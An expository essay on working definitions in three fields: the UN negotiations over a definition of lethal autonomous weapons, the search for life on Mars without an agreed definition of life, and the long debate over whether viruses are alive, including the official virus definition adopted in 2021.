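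According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's sitting, South Africa wanted paragraph 25 to require that a system can "positively identify" its target. This would have excluded the mine and, on a strict reading, a drone that often mistakes tractors for tanks, even though such a drone needs rules more than an accurate one does. Reliability belongs in the rules for using a weapon, because requiring it in the definition would exempt the least reliable weapons from those rules.

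Lundgren and Wood consider the wording of paragraph 25 far too broad because it covers many interceptors, even though their usual targets have nobody on board. These systems are covered because debris from a destroyed missile can fall on an inhabited area and kill people. The breadth would do little harm if the duties were light, but a ban based on paragraph 25 alone could take away a ship's defence against missiles.

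Anti-radiation missiles show why it is awkward to combine a test of capability with an exclusion that depends on a human decision. Suppose a missile can either attack one radar that its crew has chosen or search for any radar that is transmitting. Its capability always makes it an autonomous weapon. But if the crew chooses the radar, that choice is grounds for exclusion under the second sentence of qualification A. Negotiators would have to decide whether that sentence exempts the missile or only that attack.

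The Israeli-made Harpy is a loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals and dives at the source. If its operators tell it to attack any radar in the area, paragraph 25 covers it. If they have already identified the three radars around one airfield, the paragraph probably doesn't cover it, even if one of the radars has since moved next to a hospital. Brazil's objection is strongest for weapons of this kind, because they can wait for hours between launch and attack.

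### A definition built from parts

The philosophers Lundgren and Wood argue that looking for a single definition of autonomous weapons is a mistake. They prefer "engineering" definitions, which are much like working definitions, because people design weapons for many purposes and keep changing them.

Lundgren and Wood propose that a basic definition should be neutral in three ways. It should be non-prejudicial, so that it does not settle in advance whether the weapons are acceptable. It should be time-neutral, meaning it is not framed to ensure that the weapons do or don't exist yet. It should also be use-neutral, covering weapons aimed at people or equipment, for attack or defence. They criticise the British definition of 2017 for not being time-neutral. China's list is also prejudicial, because it makes indiscriminate killing part of the definition of an autonomous weapon.

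Lundgren and Wood are less fair to a definition that the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard published in 2022. It requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states, and adds that the weapon "may also" be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition makes autonomous weapons illegal from the start, because nobody could properly test a weapon that rewrites its own program. But the definition makes that ability optional, and any machine with a memory can change its internal states.

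Their own basic definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes war dogs and the bats that the United States considered fitting with incendiary devices in the Second World War. Because of the phrase "if properly functioning", a broken weapon still counts. Drafters then add whatever a particular rule requires, such as the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, or whether the weapon targets people or objects. The basic definition might be enough for a rule on testing, while a ban might cover only weapons designed to attack people.

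Some states were already considering a similar approach. In August, Sri Lanka's delegate described paragraph 25 as a neutral characterisation of all such weapons and asked for a separate, unconditional ban on those that target human beings. This is a good way to draft because states can agree on the general category without agreeing on what to forbid. But they still have to choose the additions, and a state that opposes a ban will oppose any addition that makes one possible.

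One proposed addition, Lundgren and Wood's requirement that "lethal" mean *designed* to kill, would deal with the falling debris but would be risky in a treaty. The Chair noted that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose, and Ireland had warned that "designed to" would create another loophole. A manufacturer could market a drone as a weapon against vehicles even if it was just as effective against people. A test of capability covers too much, but inspectors can check what a weapon does without relying on its maker's account of its purpose.

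### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

The week after the group adopted its report, the parties met to prepare for their review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing, and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the report at the last minute.

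The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed, though Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

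On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up the presumption. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions, although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

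### Was the definition the obstacle?

These events support the view that the definition was never the real obstacle. The disputed words in November concerned how far states would commit themselves, and Løvold mentions no dispute over paragraph 25. Russia's objection to new restrictions would apply under any definition. States that wanted a treaty were willing to start with an imperfect text. Ireland's delegate called it futile to seek a watertight characterisation before negotiations, and Bangladesh's was "not in quest of perfection". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the September report incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiating.

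The opposing view is that the definition was too hedged to count as a real agreement. The Chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph was only descriptive and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Perhaps states accepted the wording only because it was not binding. A year earlier, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) had listed the definition among the main disagreements. States with weapons like the Harpy would have good reason to reopen it once a ban was at stake.

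The hedging shows that the dispute over the definition isn't finished, but not that it caused the failure in November. If it had, some state would have accepted binding rules in principle but held out over which weapons they covered, and Løvold's account gives no sign of one. That account is partisan, though, and much of the bargaining was private. It also reveals little about the earlier years, when arguments over definitions may have taken up a lot of time. States that wanted no treaty had little reason to end those arguments.

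The lack of a definition probably slowed the talks, but the consensus rule and the opposition of a few powerful states did more to block a treaty. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the CCW. The definition would matter more in negotiations without a Russian or American veto, because governments that favour a treaty would have to decide whether it covers weapons they already own.

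## How do scientists look for life without agreeing what life is?

Scientists search for life beyond Earth without an agreed definition of life by deciding in advance what would count as evidence of it. They have many definitions to choose from, and Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017), in *What are definitions of life good for?*, mention a catalogue of 40 that researchers proposed in 2002 alone. Deciding in advance what counts as evidence has not prevented disputes, the longest of which concerns two landers that reached Mars in 1976.

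### NASA's working definition

NASA uses the best-known definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Scientists advising the agency developed it in discussions in the early 1990s, and Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who studies the origin of life, published it in 1994. A system undergoes Darwinian evolution if it makes copies of itself with small inherited differences, and the variants that copy themselves best become more common.

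This definition is convenient for chemists who study the origin of life, because it lets them say that a mixture in a flask would become alive when it starts to evolve. It works less well for individual organisms. Mules are plainly alive, but nearly all of them are sterile and can't pass on their genes. The last surviving rabbit couldn't reproduce either, because it would have no mate. A dormant bacterial spore can go for years with almost no chemical activity, which is hard to call self-sustaining.

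Defenders can reply that evolution happens to populations, so the definition was never about single organisms. Even a healthy rabbit in a field full of rabbits does not evolve. On this view, a mule is a living thing because it is a product of the larger system, life. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, respond that separating "life" from "living entities" needs a better reason than protecting the definition. They also cite the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that early organisms might have fed and multiplied before they could copy themselves exactly enough to evolve. The distinction doesn't help with this case. If a probe found such creatures on Mars, few biologists would call them lifeless.

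A probe could hardly apply NASA's definition anyway, because evolution takes many generations and nobody knows how long a Martian microbe would take to reproduce or what conditions it would need. Cleland and Chyba do not consider this decisive, since somebody may yet invent a test. But it means that the definition is a working one, not an operational one, although Mariscal calls it operational.

### What the Viking landers tested for

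The two Viking landers predate NASA's definition of life, but their designers had to decide what Martian microbes would do. *The Biology Instrument for the Viking Mars Mission* (Brown, Adelson and colleagues, 1978) describes a 15.5-kilogram box containing three experiments. NASA chose several experiments because it thought no single one would be adequate, and each rested on different assumptions about Martian biology.

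The pyrolytic release experiment was based on the assumption that Martian organisms would be adapted to Martian conditions. The lander kept soil under a lamp that imitated sunlight, in air containing radioactive carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide, usually without adding water. After five days it flushed out the gas and baked the soil. Radioactive organic matter in the soil would be a sign of life, because it would mean that something had built the carbon into its own substance, as plants do.

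In the labelled release experiment, the lander moistened soil with a weak solution of simple organic compounds containing radioactive carbon. Any microbes that consumed the compounds should give off radioactive gas. The gas exchange experiment provided the most Earth-like conditions, with a rich nutrient broth, and its designers counted changes in the gases above the soil as a possible sign of life. All three experiments could also run on soil that the lander had first heated enough to kill microbes. A reaction that occurred in fresh soil but not in heated soil would suggest life.

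All three Viking experiments produced a reaction. In the labelled release experiment, fresh soil gave off radioactive gas, but soil heated to 160 °C for three hours did not. Its designers, Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, had said to expect this result from life. In the gas exchange experiment, the soil released oxygen as soon as it became damp, before it touched any nutrients, and it still released about half as much after being heated to 145 °C. The pyrolytic release experiment found a little new organic matter, but its designer, Norman Horowitz, thought the reaction withstood heat too well to be biological. The team's first report, *The Viking Biological Investigation* (1976), left the question of life open.

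### "No organics. No life."

Results from another instrument settled the matter for most scientists. It heated soil to as much as 500 °C and analysed the vapours for organic molecules, the carbon compounds that make up all known organisms. It found none that the team thought came from Mars. NASA had not intended this as a test for life, but Cleland and Chyba point out that it became one, based on a biochemical definition of life as made of organic molecules. The three biology experiments used a definition based on metabolism, the chemistry by which organisms feed and grow. Martian soil passed the metabolic test in the labelled release experiment but seemed to fail the biochemical one.

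According to NASA's official history of the Viking mission, Ezell and Ezell's *On Mars* (1984), the project scientist Gerald Soffen would have accepted negative biology results alongside organic molecules, but not positive results without organic molecules. Harold Klein, who led the biology team, compared the nutrients the landers added to the soil with a steak, which decomposes whether somebody eats it or drops it into acid. Something lifeless in the soil might have broken down the nutrients, as acid would a steak. In *The Viking biological experiments on Mars* (1978), Klein concluded that oxidants, chemicals that attack organic matter, might explain the reactions. He also admitted that the labelled release data alone would have counted as "presumptive evidence of biology".

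The reason for dismissing that evidence later turned out to be weak. In 2008 another lander, Phoenix, found perchlorate in Martian soil. This salt does little in the cold but destroys organic matter when heated, and Viking's instrument had heated its samples. The instrument had also detected two simple chlorine compounds, which the team attributed to contamination from Earth. In 2010 researchers added perchlorate to desert soil, heated it and got the same two compounds, as JPL's *Missing Piece Inspires New Look at Mars Puzzle* reports. Viking may therefore have destroyed the molecules it was looking for. Cleland and Chyba note that even without perchlorate, the instrument could have missed a million bacterial cells in a gram of soil.

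Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues (2025), in *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis*, want scientists to reconsider the Viking results. They quote Soffen's verdict at the time, "That's the ballgame. No organics. No life", and complain that it ended the scientific argument before it had properly begun. They think all three experiments were positive by the standards their designers had set. They propose a microbe that makes organic matter in sunlight and stores oxygen overnight, which would explain the oxygen the damp soil released.

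But perchlorate also makes a chemical explanation more plausible. In *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited*, McKay, Quinn and Stoker (2025) argue that cosmic rays turn some of it into hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. In the laboratory, hypochlorite released gas from Viking's nutrients at about the rate seen on Mars, and was destroyed by heat. McKay also worked on the 2010 study that helped undermine the old argument against life, but he still thinks chemistry is the better explanation.

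That explanation doesn't easily account for one result. Soil stored in the lander for 141 Martian days at between 10 and 26 °C stopped reacting, as it might if microbes in it had died. McKay and colleagues suggest that the hypochlorite decayed, but nobody has reproduced this in a laboratory. Their case is still stronger, because perchlorate is known to exist on Mars, while the oxygen-storing microbe is a guess made to fit the data. Benner and colleagues propose the microbe only as a hypothesis to start a debate.

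In the Viking dispute, Levin, Horowitz and Klein disagreed about whether something lifeless could produce the same readings as a living microbe. A better definition of life would not have settled this, because all three would have called a Martian microbe alive if they had seen one feeding. They needed to know more about Martian soil. Their assumptions about life mattered earlier, when they chose the experiments, because an organism that didn't behave as they expected might never have produced a reading.

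### The case against defining life

Cleland, a philosopher, and Chyba, an astrobiologist, think that attempts to define life are premature. Their argument has five steps:

1. Apart from stipulations, a definition analyses a concept that people already have.
2. This works for a category such as "bachelor", which depends on human interests, but not for a natural kind, meaning a category whose members nature determines.
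3. Life may well be a natural kind.
4. If so, only a scientific theory can reveal what living things have in common.
5. No such theory exists yet, so arguments about the definition will go on without end.

The problem has been compared to defining water before chemists knew about molecules. People could describe water as wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching, but other liquids might share those features, and different people would have chosen different features. Alchemists, for example, called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, "strong water". Molecular theory removed the confusion by identifying water as H2O, which also explained why it behaves as it does. Biologists who define life by reproduction, growth and metabolism may be like people who defined water by the properties they could sense.

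Cleland and Chyba's third step is the least certain, as they acknowledge. If life is not a natural kind, people can define the word however suits them. Cleland and Chyba also argue against definitions that claim to reveal the nature of life, which a working definition does not claim to do. Their argument therefore gives researchers a reason to treat a working definition as provisional, but not to do without one. According to Mariscal, Cleland has since recommended using "tentative criteria" instead of definitions. In practice, these may be hard to distinguish from a working definition that its users are willing to revise.

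The philosopher Edouard Machery goes further in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2011), arguing that defining life is impossible if "life" means the everyday concept and pointless if it means a scientific one.

Machery's argument about the everyday concept of life relies on psychology. People recognise typical members of a category faster than unusual ones, which would be odd if they checked each one against a definition. And if "murder" meant "kill" plus some further conditions, people should take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but experiments have found no difference. According to the leading theories of concepts, people judge whether something is alive by its resemblance to familiar cases or by what would best explain its features. No list of necessary and sufficient conditions is likely to match all those judgements. One could ignore the judgements that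 don't fit, but there are many ways to choose which to ignore, and each would lead to a different definition.

Scientists have too many good definitions of life. Researchers on the origin of life need a lenient one that covers things simpler than any cell. Researchers in artificial life, who study things such as computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory, need a strict one, because a program that met only a lenient standard would not be impressive. A definition based on evolution works better in a laboratory, where chemists can watch molecules evolve, than on a space mission. Machery sees no reason to expect these fields to agree, and asks which of their definitions would tell us what life is if they don't.

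That question is serious for anyone who wants a single answer, but much less troubling for a chemist and a mission planner who each need a definition for their own work.

### Definitions as research tools

The philosopher Kelly Smith replied to the sceptics in a 2016 paper, *Life is hard*. Smith argues that they demand a definition with necessary and sufficient conditions and no counterexamples, an ideal that many philosophers reject and that may not suit biology. Smith also thinks planetary science before the discovery of planets around other stars is a fairer comparison than alchemy. Astronomers then knew the planets of only one star. Their ideas about planets were incomplete but good enough to guide a search, and the discoveries corrected those ideas.

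Knuuttila and Loettgers accuse Cleland, Chyba and Machery of treating every definition as a way to sort the living from the non-living. They identify three other kinds. A theoretical definition draws together ideas and results around a central concept. A transdisciplinary definition uses general terms that researchers from different fields can connect to their own work. NASA's definition is an example, since chemists are familiar with "chemical system" and biologists with "Darwinian evolution". A diagnostic definition is a short guide to what to look for when scientists can observe life only indirectly.

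In a 2018 paper, Leonardo Bich and Sara Green defend what they call operational definitions, whose conditions researchers can build, manipulate and test in a laboratory. This requirement is looser than Bridgman's. One of Machery's own examples supports their view. In 1998 a group of chemists who had adopted Joyce's definition concluded that their self-copying molecules needed to multiply exponentially. If molecules multiply more slowly, better copiers tend to coexist with worse ones instead of replacing them, and natural selection has little effect. The definition gave the chemists a specific goal, whether or not it was the right account of life.

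Quanta Magazine quotes Bich and Green's view that the value of definitions depends on "their impact on research" and not on consensus, and reports that other philosophers regard this as an intellectual cop-out. The criticism is fair if somebody offers a laboratory definition as an answer to what life is. A definition that guides research well in one direction can also discourage people from looking in others. Knuuttila and Loettgers accept that operational definitions matter in experiments but doubt that these cover everything scientists do with definitions of life.

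In *The Meaning of ‘Life’*, Dupré (2025) asks why anybody needs to know whether a thing is alive. Once biologists know what a virus does, it is unclear what they would learn by calling it living or non-living. Dupré also criticises the physicist Sara Walker's proposal to use an "assembly index", roughly the number of steps needed to build an object from smaller parts. Dupré says Walker treats anything that needs more than 15 steps as alive, and objects that this would include a smartphone.

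Scientists searching for life need to know what lifeless processes cannot make, and they can study that without deciding where the line between living and nonliving falls. A smartphone on Mars, for example, would be excellent evidence of life somewhere, even though the phone itself is not alive.

### Grading the evidence

After Viking, NASA moved away from testing directly for living organisms. On later missions, it has mostly investigated whether Mars was once habitable and whether organic matter survives there, as *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars* describes. Researchers have also tried to agree on how strong different kinds of evidence are.

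*The Ladder of Life Detection* (2018), by Marc Neveu and colleagues, ranks features of life by how strongly they would indicate it. Darwinian evolution ranks highest, followed by growth and reproduction, then metabolism. The molecules that organisms use rank lower, and conditions in which life could exist rank last. The features near the top are more convincing, but a robot has little chance of observing them. Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are easier to detect but weaker evidence, because meteorites contain them too. Many amino acids come in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Lifeless chemistry usually makes the two forms in similar amounts, but organisms on Earth build their proteins from only one, so amino acids are better evidence if nearly all have the same handedness.

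The ladder is meant to help people design missions, and it also sets rules for interpreting the results. The rules treat life as the hypothesis of last resort, which means accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms. A false announcement of life would embarrass NASA, while a later mission could still find a microbe that an earlier one missed.

A team led by James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, proposed a scale for reporting discoveries in 2021. Scientists can say which of its seven levels a finding has reached without declaring whether they have found life. The Perseverance rover provided a good example in July 2024, when it drilled into a spotted mudstone, nicknamed Cheyava Falls, in a valley where a river once flowed. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the rock contains organic carbon and that its spots probably contain vivianite, an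 iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulphide. The table applies the scale to that evidence.

| Level | What scientists must show | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A possible sign of life | Yes |
| 2 | The sign is not contamination | Very probably: the minerals are part of the rock |
| 3 | Organisms could produce it in that environment | Arguably: microbes help to form both minerals in mud on Earth |
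| 4 | No known non-biological source is plausible there | No |
| 5 | A second, independent sign of life | No |
| 6 | New observations rule out explanations proposed since the announcement | No |
| 7 | Independent observations of behaviour predicted for the organisms | No |

On this reading the rock reaches level 3 at most. Some microbes on Earth get energy by using organic matter to convert iron and sulphate into other forms, and they can leave vivianite and greigite behind. Similar reactions can happen without life, but turning sulphate into sulphide then normally takes temperatures well above 100 °C, and the rock shows no sign of having been that hot. Non-biological reactions could still have altered the iron at lower temperatures, and Hurowitz and colleagues could not rule out a non-biological source for the sulphide. They called the find a "potential biosignature". A scientist quoted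 by the Space.com columnist David says some geologists interpret such spots as evidence of organisms. Laboratories on Earth could examine the minerals much more closely, but the core the rover drilled is still on Mars.

The scale still relies on some assumptions about life. At level 3, scientists have to say what organisms could do in a particular place, and their knowledge of organisms comes mostly from Earth. Evidence of a very unfamiliar kind of life might never get past that level.

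Level 4 is also difficult because scientists can rule out only the explanations they have thought of, and in 1976 nobody on the Viking team had considered perchlorate. In National Geographic's *Here's where NASA is looking for alien life in our solar system*, the palaeobiologist Sean McMahon said that researchers look for a signal above a baseline, but "most of the time, we don't know what's in the baseline". Laboratory work on lifeless chemistry can therefore strengthen or weaken a claim as much as another mission can.

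The scale also grades only positive findings, and a failure to find signs of life may be very weak evidence that there is none. *Life on Mars, can we detect it?* (Stoker, 2023) discusses a study of samples from a Chilean desert that closely resembles the area Perseverance is exploring. The samples contained traces of life, but instruments like those now on Mars were not sensitive enough to identify them.

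## Are viruses alive, and why has virology not needed an answer?

Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, but virologists have studied, classified and fought them without an answer. A virus is, roughly, a piece of genetic material (DNA or RNA), usually in a protein coat, that can multiply only inside a cell. NASA's definition of life excludes viruses because they cannot sustain themselves. But Harris and Hill (2021) point out in *A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life* that some bacteria can't survive outside a host cell either, and biologists rarely question whether those are alive. Virologists have had more trouble deciding what counts as a virus, and they have revised their working definition several times since the 1890s.

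### What passes the filter

In 1892 the Russian botanist Dmitri Ivanovsky strained sap from diseased tobacco plants through a porcelain filter fine enough to hold back bacteria, but the sap still infected healthy plants. A poison from bacteria could have explained this. The Dutch microbiologist Martinus Beijerinck later found that the filtered sap was just as infectious after he diluted it. Dilution weakens a poison, so the agent had to be multiplying in the plants.

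Researchers soon found similar agents behind foot-and-mouth disease and yellow fever, and called them "filterable viruses". This was an operational definition, under which a virus was anything that passed through the filter and caused disease. Koonin, Dolja and colleagues (2021) note in *Viruses Defined by the Position of the Virosphere within the Replicator Space* that this definition mostly described what a virus was not.

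The filter test also classed some bacteria as viruses. In 1898 French researchers found that the agent of a lung disease in cattle could pass through a filter, but they could also grow it without living cells and see it, barely, under a microscope. It was a very small bacterium. According to *Development of the virus concept as reflected in corpora of studies*, this encouraged people who thought that all viruses were tiny microbes that better techniques would eventually make visible.

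In 1935 the American chemist Wendell Stanley crystallized tobacco mosaic virus and found that the crystals could still infect plants. Adams writes in *On The Fringes Of Life* that scientists had presumed viruses were living organisms, but the crystals made them seem more like chemicals. Stanley thought the crystals were pure protein, but the British researchers Frederick Bawden and Norman Pirie soon found that they also contained RNA. In 1937 Pirie published an essay arguing that the terms "life" and "living" were meaningless. Pirie (1948) still raised the question a decade later, titling one part of a history, *Development of ideas on the nature of viruses*, "Microbes or molecules?"

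### "Viruses are viruses"

The French microbiologist André Lwoff offered a definition based on how viruses work. In *The concept of virus* (1957), Lwoff described them as potentially disease-causing entities that multiply only inside cells and have an infectious phase. They also had to meet four criteria:

1. A virus has only one type of nucleic acid, either DNA or RNA, whereas a cell has both.
2. It multiplies from its genetic material alone, whereas a cell reproduces from all its parts together.
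3. It cannot grow or divide in two.
4. It has no system of its own for producing chemical energy.

In 1966 Lwoff and his colleague Paul Tournier added that viruses rely on their host's ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in every cell. They held that viruses lack the genes for ribosomes and for transfer RNAs, the molecules that bring ribosomes the building blocks of proteins.

Lwoff left out size, although it was the best-known feature of viruses. In *20 years of research on giant viruses* (2025), Bosmon, Abergel and Claverie explain that he wanted no measurements, because a measurement needs a threshold and he believed that nothing could lie between a virus and a cell.

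Lwoff considered it a matter of taste whether to call viruses organisms. The Nobel lecture *Interaction among Virus, Cell, and Organism* (1965) defines an organism as a system of interdependent structures and functions, made of cells. A virus particle is not such a system, but a virus has genes that mutate and pass to its descendants, which ordinary chemicals do not. Putting viruses in either group would have hidden something important about them, so Lwoff gave them a category of their own. The 1957 lecture concluded that "viruses should be considered as viruses because viruses are viruses". The statement is circular, but the four criteria had already given researchers a way to tell a virus from a cell.

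### The virus that looked like a bacterium

In 1992, investigators looking for the cause of a pneumonia outbreak in Bradford, England, took water from a cooling tower. Timothy Rowbotham, a public health microbiologist, found small round objects inside amoebae from the water. The objects were visible under an ordinary microscope and reacted to a standard stain as many bacteria do, so researchers named them "Bradford coccus".

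According to *Acanthamoeba polyphaga mimivirus and other giant viruses*, the supposed bacterium failed every other test. Researchers could not isolate it, antibiotics did not stop it, and they could not find the ribosomal gene normally used to identify bacteria. In the early 2000s a laboratory in Marseille examined it with an electron microscope and saw particles about 0.75 micrometres across with twenty sides, a common shape for viruses. After entering an amoeba, the particles seemed to vanish for a while before new ones appeared. Viruses do this because they come apart inside a cell and the cell assembles new ones, whereas bacteria stay whole and divide. In 2003 the team announced that it was a virus and called it Mimivirus, for "microbe-mimicking".

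*Mimiviridae*, a review of this virus family, attributes the ten-year delay to virologists, none of whom was ready to believe that a virus particle could be as big as a bacterium. That is probably not the whole explanation, because work on the microbe also lapsed for a few years.

Lwoff's definition would not have caused this mistake. But virologists had kept using filters as a convenient first step in preparing samples, and Bosmon and colleagues say that passing through a filter became a major criterion again. The test had replaced the criterion it was supposed to check, so anything too big for the filter was removed before anybody could find out whether it was a virus. The mistake probably did more harm to virology than to patients. Dare, Chittaganpitch and Erdman (2008), in *Screening Pneumonia Patients for Mimivirus*, tested 496 samples from pneumonia patients and found mimivirus in none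 of them.

Mimivirus has a genome of 1.181 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), compared with 331,000 for the previous record holder, and encodes 979 proteins. It strains two of Lwoff's criteria:

- **Multiplying from genetic material alone.** A Mimivirus particle also has to bring in proteins that start reading its genes, because the bare DNA isn't enough.
- **No genes for transfer RNAs.** Mimivirus has six, along with several other genes for parts of the protein-building machinery.

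Some giant viruses found later even have genes for enzymes involved in producing energy, but no known giant virus can make a ribosome or divide in two. Pandoraviruses, discovered by a French team, have genomes of up to 2.47 million base pairs. In *My microbiology hero*, Claverie (2018) recalls that he and the rest of the team went back to Lwoff's criteria to convince themselves and their referees that these were viruses.

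### Do viruses belong on the tree of life?

Mimivirus revived the argument about whether viruses are alive. In 2008 Didier Raoult, one of its discoverers, and the biologist Patrick Forterre proposed dividing organisms into two groups. Bacteria, plants and animals would be "ribosome-encoding organisms", and viruses would be "capsid-encoding organisms", after the capsid, the protein shell around a virus's genes. Their proposal defined viruses by a feature they have and classed them as organisms.

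A year later David Moreira and Purificación López-García published ten reasons for keeping viruses off the tree of life, biologists' diagram of how species are related. Their first reason was that viruses are not alive. They claimed that "viruses neither replicate nor evolve, they are evolved by cells" (quoted in Harris and Hill). They also argued that viruses do not share a common ancestor, and that giant viruses took their cell-like genes from the cells they infected.

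Forterre replied that people call viruses lifeless because they think only of the particle, or virion. A virion does nothing until it enters a cell, much as a seed does almost nothing until it germinates. In *To be or not to be alive*, Forterre uses "virocell" for an infected cell in which the virus's genes are active. On this view, the virocell is the living form of the virus, and it produces virions instead of dividing.

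Both sides agree that the cell provides the ribosomes and that the virus's genes can take control of them. They disagree about whether to attribute what happens next to the virus or to the cell, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would decide this.

Their dispute about ancestry is different because comparing genes can help to settle it. Moreira and López-García have a strong case here, because no gene is common to all viruses, and Koonin and colleagues conclude that viruses arose many times from other kinds of genetic elements. Harris and Hill accept that nobody can draw a single family tree for viruses, but they still want viruses included in the tree of life because viruses and cells have exchanged genes and shaped each other's evolution. Whether to include viruses depends on what the tree is meant to show, and biologists can decide that without deciding what is alive.

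Forterre's criticism matters for research. *From Mimivirus to Mirusvirus*, a review of giant viruses, argues that biologists who equated a virus with its virion came to see viruses as simple, passive things outside life. But a researcher can correct that mistake without calling viruses alive. In *Organization and evolution of the virosphere and the replicator space*, Krupovic and Koonin (2026) deny that viruses are life forms, because a virus doesn't keep a continuous physical structure from one generation to the next, but they still describe in detail how viruses evolve inside cells.

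### A definition for deciding what to classify

The International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses adopted an official definition of a virus in March 2021. It defines a virus as a mobile genetic element that encodes at least one major protein of the particle enclosing its own genetic material. Mobile genetic elements are pieces of DNA or RNA that can get themselves copied and moved within or between cells. An element that no longer encodes such a protein also counts as a virus if it clearly descends from one that did.

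The committee calls the definition operational. It does not specify a procedure, as Bridgman would have required, but researchers can often apply it by checking a genome for the gene for a particle protein. According to Kuhn and Koonin (2023), in *Viriforms*, the committee wrote the definition for practical rather than philosophical purposes. It started with tobacco mosaic virus as the perfect example and revised its draft until it covered as many accepted viruses as possible. The purpose was to decide which elements virologists should classify, and a definition that excluded half of their existing catalogue would have been useless for that. The same method would be circular if used to discover what viruses really are.

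Almost every virus the committee had already classified met the definition. The main exception was a family found in parasitic wasps. A female wasp injects virus-like particles into a caterpillar along with her eggs, and the particles disable the caterpillar's immune system so that the young wasps can develop. These particles descend from viruses, at least in some of the wasps, but they contain wasp DNA and cannot start an infection. The committee created a new category for them, "viriforms".

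The table applies the definition to ordinary and difficult cases.

| Entity | Does it encode a main protein of its own particle? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco mosaic virus | Yes | Virus |
| Mimivirus | Yes | Virus |
| Narnavirus, a bare RNA found in fungi | No, but its ancestors did | Virus |
| Viroid | No, it encodes no proteins | Viroid, a separate category |
| Obelisk | Not as far as its discoverers could tell | Unclear |
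| *Sukunaarchaeum* | No | Not a virus |

Viroids are loops of RNA, 220 to 450 letters long, that infect plants. Theodor Diener identified the first one in a potato disease. It met Lwoff's definition of a virus, although it had no coat and was too short to encode the proteins needed to copy it. Diener called it a viroid rather than a virus. The committee has kept viroids separate from viruses and requires that they encode no proteins.

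Obelisks are harder to classify. Ivan Zheludev and colleagues described them in 2024, after finding them in genetic data from bacteria in the human mouth and gut. They are RNA loops about 1,000 letters long that look like large viroids, but they seem to encode proteins, which viroids by definition cannot do. Nobody knew what the proteins were for. If one of them packages the obelisk's RNA, obelisks will qualify as viruses. The hepatitis delta virus is a precedent. It is a viroid-like loop of RNA that encodes a protein to package itself and gets its outer envelope from another virus. Although the definition doesn't yet classify obelisks, researchers can use it to decide which experiment to do.

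*Sukunaarchaeum*, which Ryo Harada and colleagues described in 2025, is a microbe that lives with a species of marine plankton. It belongs to the archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria. Its genome has only 238,000 base pairs, about a tenth as many as the largest pandoravirus, and consists mostly of genes for copying DNA and making proteins. It has almost no genes for metabolism, so it must depend on its host for nearly everything, much as a virus does. The committee's definition still clearly excludes it from the viruses, and Raoult and Forterre would count it as a ribosome-encoding organism. It is harder to reconcile with the view that metabolism separates living things from viruses.

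The definition's weakest part is the rule about descent. Koonin and colleagues mention some plasmids, small pieces of DNA found in bacteria, which evolved from plant viruses. On a strict reading these plasmids are viruses, but Koonin and colleagues put them only on the outskirts of the virus world. They think there is no objective way to decide whether RNA elements without coats are viruses, and they expect the committee to refine its wording.

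Even so, a definition based on genes suits the way researchers now discover most viruses, which is by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of seawater, soil or faeces. They often have a genome but no particle to filter and no known host to infect. The committee recognised 1,550 species in its report of 2000, according to van Regenmortel and Mahy (2004) in *Emerging Issues in Virus Taxonomy*, and it now recognises about 17,000. *A critical analysis of the current state of virus taxonomy* disputes the committee's account of how viruses originated and its highest ranks of classification, and favours the view that a virus is a process in a cell, not an object. These disagreements affect how virologists classify viruses, but have not stopped them from adding new species to the catalogue.

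### Laws that cover viruses without calling them alive

Van Regenmortel and Mahy argue that viruses are not alive and should not count as microorganisms. The European Union's 2000 directive on biological agents at work does count them, because it defines a "micro-organism" as a microbiological entity, "cellular or non-cellular", that can replicate or transfer genetic material. It defines "biological agents" as micro-organisms, cell cultures and human parasites that may cause infection, allergy or poisoning. Stipulating a definition that includes viruses is sensible because a nurse needs protection from hepatitis B whether or not the virus is an organism.

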